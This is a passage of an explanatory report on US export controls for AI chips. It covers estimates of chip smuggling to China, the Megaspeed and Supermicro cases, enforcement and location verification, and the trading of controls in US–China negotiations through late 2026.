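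## Smuggling and enforcement

Some of the best American AI chips in China were smuggled in without a licence. The November rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but smuggled chips sit in Chinese data centres that American officials cannot inspect. They are often Blackwells, so smuggling gives Chinese developers better hardware than the US government allows them to buy. Nvidia usually still earns its normal price, because it sells the chips to a customer outside China.

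### How resale hides the final user

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell to cloud providers and distributors, who may resell the servers. Each seller knows its own customer but mostly has to rely on that customer's account of what happens next. Smuggled goods often cross several countries and pass between front companies with false papers, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. One false statement in the middle of the chain can mislead every earlier seller about the final user, even if their own sales records are accurate.

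C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most with ties to the government and the defence industry, had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These totals are small because C4ADS counted only chips named in documents.

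Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the last stage of smuggling happens fairly openly. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors in July 2024. Financing documents filed in China indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside the country from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Moonshot disputes the filings. The Information, citing six unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had trained a model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia called that far-fetched.

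### How many chips

Some researchers estimate the scale of smuggling by starting from known cases and guessing how many they have missed, while others look for gaps in trade statistics.

Grunewald and Fist (2025) took the first approach for 2024 in their CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Their median estimate was 140,000 smuggled chips, but the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year.

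Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025 combines two calculations. The first starts with alleged cases of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100e. The researchers reduce this figure for false or failed cases, then increase it for undetected ones, assuming that investigators and journalists have noticed between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggled chips. This gives a median of 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, and gives 700,000.

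The two results are close, but the first depends heavily on two cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e, and no court has ruled on either case. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by letting the Megaspeed figure fall as low as zero in its simulations.

Trade statistics don't rely on unproven allegations, but they give little information about what a server contains. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

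Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used similar data for 2026 and found much more. China records the country that made a server, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. If Taiwan sends a server to Malaysia and a trader moves it to China, China records an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. China's total for servers from Taiwan is 75 times the total Taiwan reports sending to China. Ordinary servers, which need no licence, could explain some of that gap. The price evidence is stronger. The servers China imported from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, more than the average for servers imported by the US, and few servers cost that much unless they are full of advanced AI chips.

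SemiAnalysis values this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At those prices, $11 billion would buy 24,000 to 31,000 servers, or about 200,000 to 250,000 chips, assuming eight per server. Licensed H200s cannot account for this trade, because exporters have to ship them from the United States.

SemiAnalysis's estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips is harder to check because it relies partly on private data. An H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s. It would run about 850,000 B200s, or 1.9 million H100e. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median, although SemiAnalysis also counts chips that arrived in 2026.

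The table also includes a *Financial Times* estimate of NVIDIA AI chip sales in China in the three months after Washington halted H20 exports there. The newspaper based the estimate on sales contracts, company documents and interviews, and Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises the investigation.

| Source | Period | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
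| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | Model based on known cases | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | Projection from the CNAS estimate | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Simulation based on alleged cases and Chinese sellers | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| *Financial Times* | Three months of 2025 | Contracts, documents and interviews | $1 billion |
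| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures | More than $3 billion |
| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | Trade figures and server prices | At least about $11 billion |

Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington agreed to the sales. Even half the SemiAnalysis figure for 2026 would mean that smugglers delivered more than twice as many chips, many of them better than the H200. The licence limits, the quantity cap and the 25 per cent duty would then apply to only the smaller share of chips entering China.

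Legal sales might shrink the black market. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. H200 licences are less likely to have that effect, because Beijing has let in few H200s and the most popular chip on the black market is the B200.

### The main prosecutions

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) found the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025. The table lists the main American cases, with chip counts from Epoch AI.

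| Case | Amount | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s, in a scheme involving at least $160 million of chips | The owner and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 H100s | Prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
| Supermicro employees, New York | $2.5 billion of servers | Prosecutors charged a co-founder and others in March 2026 |
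| Shuwei Shao, linked to Megaspeed | Servers with Nvidia chips | The Justice Department unsealed the indictment on 8 December 2026 |

The Supermicro case is by far the largest. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold the servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that arrived there, in April and May 2025. Grunewald cites reporting that the buyer was OBON, a little-known company in Bangkok. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred, so anyone selling to it could have asked where it planned to install them. BIS stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company, but the public heard about the case only much later.

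Other countries have also acted. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to charges over an alleged smuggling operation, in which Epoch AI counts about 10,000 H100s. Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips in 2025, and its customs officers have since stopped two large, falsely described shipments. In June 2026 they seized 72 server units worth about $13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. The other shipment was worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The two shipments together equal about 0.2 per cent of the trade that SemiAnalysis suspects for the year.

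### Megaspeed

Megaspeed started as a cloud provider in Singapore in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes its Chinese origins. Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang) ran the company until 2025. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner.

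Those purchases are well documented, and renting the chips to Chinese customers was generally lawful at the time. Megaspeed's independence is less certain, which matters because sales to a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. *New York Times* reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. C4ADS traced its ownership through a network of companies to people who may have ties to China.

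In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of its chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which later said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia says it then checked more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang has said the company counted every one. Nvidia has not said how many it found in the warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

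Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped to ship about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. Nobody has shown how many of those chips, if any, came from Megaspeed. Some American officials think she is a spy, while others consider her links to Chinese intelligence more circumstantial, according to *Report links Alice Huang to Chinese firms with smuggled Nvidia chips* (Deutscher, 2026).

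Jensen Huang's relationship with her became public at the end of October 2026. He told senators that it had lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, which covers about a year of Megaspeed's buying and probably Nvidia's audit. Nvidia opened an investigation on 8 November, and he resigned on the 12th. The board voted unanimously to bring him back on the 23rd. It said that input from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). That assurance did not address what had happened to the chips.

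Four days later Bloomberg reported on filings in which two Chinese companies at a data centre campus in the Yangtze River delta had listed Nvidia servers as collateral for loans. Deutscher counts 32 servers with H200s and two racks of 72 Blackwells each. Megaspeed had once called the campus its largest data centre, and the campus's president was a man earlier reports had identified as Alice Huang's husband. The filings are strong evidence that restricted chips are in China, because a borrower has little reason to list illegal servers it does not own as collateral. The Blackwells are the clearer sign of smuggling, since Washington has licensed some H200s. But the filings cover only about 400 chips, less than 1 per cent of the 50,000 that Nvidia's audit missed, and they do not show that Megaspeed supplied them.

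Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written statement he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, had given Alice Huang no confidential information and had not thought she was a spy. He also promised to cooperate with investigators. According to CBS News, he said under questioning that computers containing Nvidia chips sometimes ended up in Chinese hands, but that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers did not send them there. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

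Elizabeth Warren asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. He answered, "Not that I recall," and said he knew of no law enforcement request for records. Investigators may have had reasons to wait before questioning him. Commerce Department officials opened the inquiry into Megaspeed, and the Justice Department took it over after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted them to ask about Alice Huang's detention in Singapore.

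Five days after the hearing, the Justice Department unsealed its indictment of Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, who is named in CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*. Prosecutors allege that Shao, working on behalf of Megaspeed, conspired with other businessmen to divert servers to China, according to The Star's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Prosecutors will have to prove the Megaspeed allegation in court.

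### What a seller has to know

In his statement to the senators, Huang said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China, or would divert them. The legal standard is stricter, because a seller that avoids finding out about diversion also counts as knowing. Nvidia could have believed Megaspeed was honest and still have missed warning signs that it was legally required to follow up.

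When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it gave sellers a list of common diversion tactics and red flags, including some specific to data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) says the rules already require exporters to trace the final user, but that BIS does not enforce this consistently for intermediaries. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, found that BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries did not require chipmakers to check where their orders ended up.

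The standard also puts the main burden on companies that lose money if they check their customers closely. A salesperson who asks a $4.6 billion customer too many questions may lose the customer to a rival. Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted without perpetual oversight (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

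### Inspections and penalties

BIS can send an officer to check that equipment is where the buyer promised to install it. In China, these end-use checks require the Commerce Ministry's cooperation. They are easier to arrange elsewhere, but BIS has very few people to do them. In 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. A check also shows only where the servers are on that day. Epoch AI's list of diverted chips includes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation.

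Congress raised BIS's budget from $191 million in 2025 to $235 million for 2026. That has to cover every kind of dual-use export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The 2026 budget is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone. The duty on one quarter's licensed H200 sales, at most $600 million, would fund the bureau for more than two years.

BIS collected nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in 12 months, according to Fortune (2026). More than half of that came from one penalty over chipmaking equipment, $252 million against the American manufacturer Applied Materials.

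The maximum fines are high but may not deter smuggling. Epoch AI says smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who buys $100 million of them could make $50 million to $100 million. The maximum civil fine would be $200 million. At Epoch AI's median estimate of a 25 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine would be $50 million, even if BIS imposed the maximum in every detected case. Prison sentences of up to 20 years are a bigger threat, but prosecutors have to prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully, and many of the people involved live in China.

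Hiring more inspectors would probably be the cheapest improvement, and it would help almost every version of the policy. Opponents of chip sales want fewer chips in China, while supporters of a one-generation gap need to keep Blackwells out. Even a government interested only in revenue would benefit, because it collects nothing on smuggled chips. Nvidia's commercial interest in enforcement is more mixed, since it earns money on the original sale.

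### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let officials check where a chip is without visiting it. In the best-known version, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Officials could therefore confirm that a chip sold to Johor is not in China if it answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

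A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because network delays can make a chip in Johor on a congested connection look as distant as one in Shenzhen. The method can quickly confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a failed check only raises suspicion, and an inspector would still have to visit. It would have helped in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia could have concentrated on the chips that did not reply. It would not have detected Alibaba's remote use of Megaspeed's chips, because those chips were where they were supposed to be.

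Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company had developed and deployed its Fleet Intelligence tool to help detect and prevent smuggling. In December 2025, Nvidia had announced optional software of this kind that would send it readings from customers' chips, including enough data to estimate the chips' location. Smugglers have no reason to install such software voluntarily. It becomes more useful if sellers require it for large orders, because they can then investigate customers whose chips stop reporting.

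Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted, and Commerce would study further security features. The bill would do little about chips already exported, unless their owners agreed to update them.

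Some designs raise reasonable privacy objections, since a bank or government ministry may not want its data centre sending detailed readings to an American company. The delay test reveals far less, only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a server. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. A location check does not need the power to switch off a chip, but it needs a key and software that the owner cannot alter, and an error in either could weaken every chip that uses them.

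Keeping other countries' trust is the hardest problem for a government that also wants to export American AI. China's internet regulator cited the proposals for location checks when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, and other governments may have similar worries. Congress could reduce these worries by limiting the requirement to the delay test and letting customers inspect the software, though buyers would still have to trust the chip's secret key.

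## Chip controls in trade talks with China

Trade deals can weaken export controls, as smuggling does. When Gina Raimondo visited Beijing as Commerce Secretary in August 2023, Chinese officials asked her to ease the chip controls. She refused, saying that the United States did not negotiate on matters of national security. Since the summer of 2025, the Trump administration has lifted or suspended several export controls as part of deals with China, mainly to secure supplies of rare earths, a group of 17 metals needed for powerful magnets, lasers and electronics.

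Export controls are convenient to trade because they hurt the other country and BIS can lift them without asking Congress. But trading them away can undermine the reason officials give for imposing them. If BIS restricts a product because it would be dangerous in Chinese hands, then releases it in return for magnets, either the danger was small or the magnets were worth the risk. Chinese officials cannot easily tell which, so they have a reason to retaliate against the next control to see how the US responds.

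### Design software for magnets

In April 2025 China responded to Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials issued the licences slowly, and foreign manufacturers ran short within weeks. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May. The shortage threatened factory production in both Europe and the United States (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

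The two governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut tariffs for 90 days, and American officials understood that China would also release the magnets. When China was still slow to issue magnet export licences, BIS told the main suppliers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to sell in China. Washington also restricted exports of aircraft engine parts and of ethane, which Chinese plants turn into plastics. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its magnet licences, and BIS withdrew the software requirement in early July.

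The software control lasted about six weeks and probably did little for national security. Huawei had already lost access to American design software because it was on the Entity List, and the Chinese designers affected by the new requirement were as able to help the armed forces in July as in May. The control worked as a threat because Chinese companies could not quickly replace the software. But China had also seen that withholding magnets could make Washington bargain over technology.

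Trump's officials also described the H20 as part of the trade talks. When Washington dropped its objection to sales in mid-July, Lutnick said the government had put the chip "in the trade deal with the magnets". Bessent called it a negotiating chip that he had used in Geneva and London. Yet the risk that officials had cited in April, that the chips could end up in Chinese supercomputers, had not changed.

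### The affiliates rule and the South Korean deal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its next major control on 30 September 2025. Until then, exporters generally needed a licence to sell to a company on the Entity List, but often not to sell to its unlisted subsidiaries. The new "affiliates rule" automatically applied the same restrictions to any business at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the notice that soon suspended the rule, explains that the stakes of different listed owners are added together. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a parts supplier and another owns 25 per cent, exporters have to treat the supplier as listed.

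The affiliates rule matters less for AI chips than for the factories that make them. Exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent. But a listed Chinese chipmaker could order many American parts and materials through an unlisted subsidiary, and the rule closed that route. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, because many exporters stop selling to a restricted customer instead of applying.

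On 9 October China announced much wider rare earth controls. It added five elements to its list and, for the first time, claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States had long used the foreign direct product rule to claim similar authority over foreign-made chips. China also restricted some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The announcement came ten days after the affiliates rule, so Chinese officials had probably drafted much of the package before they saw that rule. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff.

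Trump and Xi settled this dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal lists these commitments, among others:

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspend the October controls | Suspend the affiliates rule for a year |
| Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, to benefit American users and their suppliers | Cut the tariffs linked to fentanyl by 10 percentage points |
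| Suspend the retaliatory tariffs announced since March 2025 | Keep higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 |
| End investigations of American semiconductor companies | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year |
| Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025, and at least 25 million in each of the next three years | |

Fortune (2025) reported that Washington also halted its plan for the 100 per cent tariff. Much of the bargain undid the autumn's escalation, but China also eased one older restriction. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory. China suspended the ban in November 2025, while Washington kept the memory control.

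BIS's notice suspending the affiliates rule is harder to reconcile with the deal. The White House listed the suspension among its concessions to China, alongside tariffs and shipping, but BIS did not mention China or a deal in its notice. It relied on its general authority to control exports and said it would keep evaluating the security interests involved. BIS also set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026, so it would be open to negotiation again in a year.

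Trump announced that rare earths and magnets would flow "openly and freely", according to The American Presidency Project's text of his statement. The White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls. Neither claim proved accurate, because China kept its April licensing system, which requires exporters to apply case by case to ship seven rare earths. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures, which matters in car motors and missiles.

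### The Beijing summit of May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, Washington had lost one of its main ways to pressure China. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's February ruling against emergency tariffs had removed a core part of Trump's tariff system. He could still use other tariff laws, but those require investigations or set limits that the emergency powers had let him avoid. Export controls therefore became more useful to him in negotiations.

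The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists mostly Chinese purchases. China approved an initial order of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy $17 billion of farm products a year, on top of the soybeans. It also restored access for American beef producers. The two presidents set up a Board of Trade, which covers only "non-sensitive goods", and a Board of Investment. Negotiations over chips therefore stayed with senior officials and the presidents.

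China conceded less on minerals than it had in Busan. The White House said only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of minerals including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about Chinese restrictions on processing equipment. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) interprets the change of wording as implicit acceptance that the April 2025 licensing system would stay. The promise is also difficult to enforce because the Chinese commerce ministry left rare earths out of its own summary, as The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) points out.

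The White House announced no concession on chips in return, but it did adopt Xi's description of the relationship as one of "strategic stability". *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts*, from the consultancy The Asia Group (2026), takes this as a sign that the administration was absorbing Xi's view of how the two countries should behave. BIS still tightened chip controls two weeks after the summit, when it issued its guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

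### Washington in September, Shenzhen in November

Both countries kept adding restrictions in other fields during the truce. In August 2026 China responded to measures from the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security by tightening controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, opening an investigation into imported printers and copiers, and placing six American entities on a countermeasure list. A Chinese spokesperson called the response "generally restrained", according to *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

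Xi visited Washington in late September. The two governments extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and hold talks on AI (The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods*, 2026). Nearly a year after Busan, Bessent said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling behind on the other farm products. American officials complained that rare earth deliveries were also falling short (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026).

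On 9 November both sides carried out the extension. BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule one day before the rule would have returned, and China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also kept its export ban on 16 American entities suspended, although exporters still have to apply for permission to supply them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

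Six days later BIS released its rule on rented chips, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the American restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). In these complaints, the ministries treat the truce as a promise not to add new technology controls. The White House's published accounts of the deals contain no such promise, though the two presidents may have understood each other differently in private.

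Trump and Xi reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026), and their governments did not announce a starting date for the $30 billion of tariff cuts. The meeting was still unusually friendly. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China Money Network reported that Trump seemed to treat limits on the best chips as separate from continued sales of older ones. That would let him offer Xi H200s without changing the rental rule.

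China could soon have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension for two months (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)).

### The position in early December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule suspended through 10 January 2027. China still bans dual-use exports to American military users, although it has suspended another clause of the same 2024 notice, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). An American arms maker may therefore be unable to buy a metal from China that an American carmaker can buy.

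| Measure | Country | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | Suspended through 10 January 2027 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Licence rule on rented chips | United States | In force since 19 November 2026 | Morrison Foerster |
| Rare earth controls of October 2025 | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | AsiaOne |
| Ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 | Xinhua |
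| Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | China | In force | Global Rift |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | China | In force | Global Times |
| Countermeasures against the rule on rented chips | China | Threatened on 17 November | Global Times |

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, told Ganglani that the negotiations might run up to the January deadline. The dates slightly favour China because, if the truce lapses on 10 January, Beijing can bring back its rare earth controls at once and still hold the gallium ban as a threat for another 17 days.

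### What each side can withhold

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift, and makes 94 per cent of finished magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's 2025 estimate. Between 2020 and 2023, 70 per cent of American imports of rare earth compounds and metals came from China, according to the US Geological Survey. Actual dependence was greater, because some imports from Japan, Malaysia and Estonia originated in China. China also makes almost all the world's primary gallium, which is used in radar and power electronics. The United States has produced none since 1987.

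Washington can withhold advanced AI chips, design software, aircraft engines, and machines and parts for chip factories. These products are worth far more than the minerals, but withholding minerals can do damage faster. A hypothetical factory builds 1,000 cars a day, each worth $40,000 and containing $200 of Chinese magnets. Without the magnets, it loses $40 million of output a day for lack of $200,000 of parts. A Chinese AI lab that loses access to H200s will progress more slowly, but it can keep working with the chips it already has, Huawei's chips or smuggled ones.

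China had an advantage in the 2025 negotiations because American officials facing idle car factories needed a solution within weeks, while most benefits of chip controls take years to appear.

China weakens its position each time it restricts mineral exports as leverage, just as American cutoffs have sent Chinese customers to Huawei. After China restricted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan paid for mines and processing elsewhere, and cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over roughly a decade. Chinese officials can limit this effect by issuing licences slowly and suspending their harshest measures, which keeps customers worried but not desperate. But the Japanese example is only moderately encouraging for Washington, because Japan still bought most of its rare earths from China after ten years of effort.

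### Does bargaining invite more pressure?

The objection to trading away controls is that each deal encourages Beijing to ask for another. China restricted magnets and regained access to design software. It announced wider controls in October 2025 and won a suspension of the affiliates rule that has lasted more than a year. It still kept the April licensing system that had started the dispute. China's request in August 2025 for relief from the memory controls also suggests that its negotiators considered even the older controls negotiable.

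They did not get that relief, which is an important limit on the objection. Washington mostly gave up controls it had just introduced. The software requirement was six weeks old, the H20 requirement three months old and the affiliates rule less than two months old. In its trade deals with China, the administration has kept its controls on Blackwells, memory and chipmaking equipment. The main exception is the H200, which had been controlled since its launch. Trump agreed to allow its sale to China less than six weeks after the Busan meeting, but neither government announced a Chinese concession in return.

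Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that new US controls are negotiable for a few months and that older ones usually last. This would encourage them to retaliate while a control is still new. The prospect of suspension also makes new controls less effective from the start. A supplier that expects BIS to suspend a rule has little reason to spend money checking who owns its customers, and a Chinese subsidiary can wait for the next summit.

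The rule on rented chips is the best evidence against the objection. BIS released it four days before the Shenzhen meeting. China protested, but the meeting went ahead and China then extended its mineral suspension. China Money Network quotes Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing blames divisions in the administration for the new curbs and regards Trump as "Xi's best option". If she is right, Beijing held back because it expected to do better by negotiating with Trump than by punishing him. That restraint may not last. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in the same report, expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January.

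Defenders of the deals can reply that Washington had no better choice, which is convincing for June 2025. American factories could not get enough magnets elsewhere, and refusing to bargain would have meant accepting closures to keep a six-week-old control on design software. The argument is weaker for the Busan deal, where the administration traded the affiliates rule as part of a package that included soybeans and shipping. Exchanging one country's technology control for another's at least trades similar things, but when farm purchases are part of the bargain, a security control can be given up for an ordinary commercial gain.

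They can also argue that stable relations are good for security. The two countries have held talks on AI risks during the truce, and Trump and Xi have declared common aims on Iran and North Korea. Two countries with nuclear weapons and competing AI programmes have good reason to keep talking. But it is unclear how much of this depended on concessions over export controls. In Shenzhen, the Chinese government pledged more cooperation on AI on the same day that the rental rule took effect, so Washington has at least once tightened a control and kept the talks going.

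The strongest version of the reply is that the deals give America time to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and to support a second magnet factory. The company expects the factory to start production in 2028 and to raise the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, which is only a few per cent of what China makes. If each extension lasts two months, the truce would need six more to reach January 2028.

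## Who decides chip policy

The president can settle any dispute in Washington about chip exports, but Trump's officials disagree, and he has sided with different ones at different times. The December 2025 approval of H200 sales and the November 2026 rule on rented chips came out of very different processes.

### The H200 approval

Nvidia first asked to sell China a better chip than the H200. Before Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Jensen Huang wanted permission to sell the Blackwell-based B30A. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Marco Rubio, Howard Lutnick and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, all advised against the sale, and Trump did not offer the chip to Xi. Colleagues later accused Lutnick, who had opposed this sale, of shielding chip sales.

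Less than six weeks later, Trump approved H200 sales to China. Huang had made the dependence argument to him directly, and David Sacks supported sales from inside the White House. Bloomberg reported that officials had considered options ranging from no sales to unrestricted sales, and that they believed Huawei already had systems close to Nvidia's. The H200 was a compromise. The officials seem to have overestimated how many chips Huawei could supply, since its 910C sold out the following summer.

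Normally a licensing dispute reaches the president only if the departments can't resolve it. This time Trump announced the decision first, and the departments then acted to carry it out. BIS published a rule 36 days later with limits that fitted the H200. Lutnick had supplied the national security finding for the tariff that collects the government's 25 per cent. Officials could still refuse individual licences, but no longer had a say in whether China should get this class of chip.

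### The rule of November 2026

Tightening the controls took much longer. According to Caputo and Curi, who interviewed six senior people, Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Each time, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, resisted carrying it out.

The November argument began in the White House Situation Room, where Bessent asked Lutnick why Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took Bessent's side. When Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump called Elon Musk, who also favoured the controls, and told the group to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

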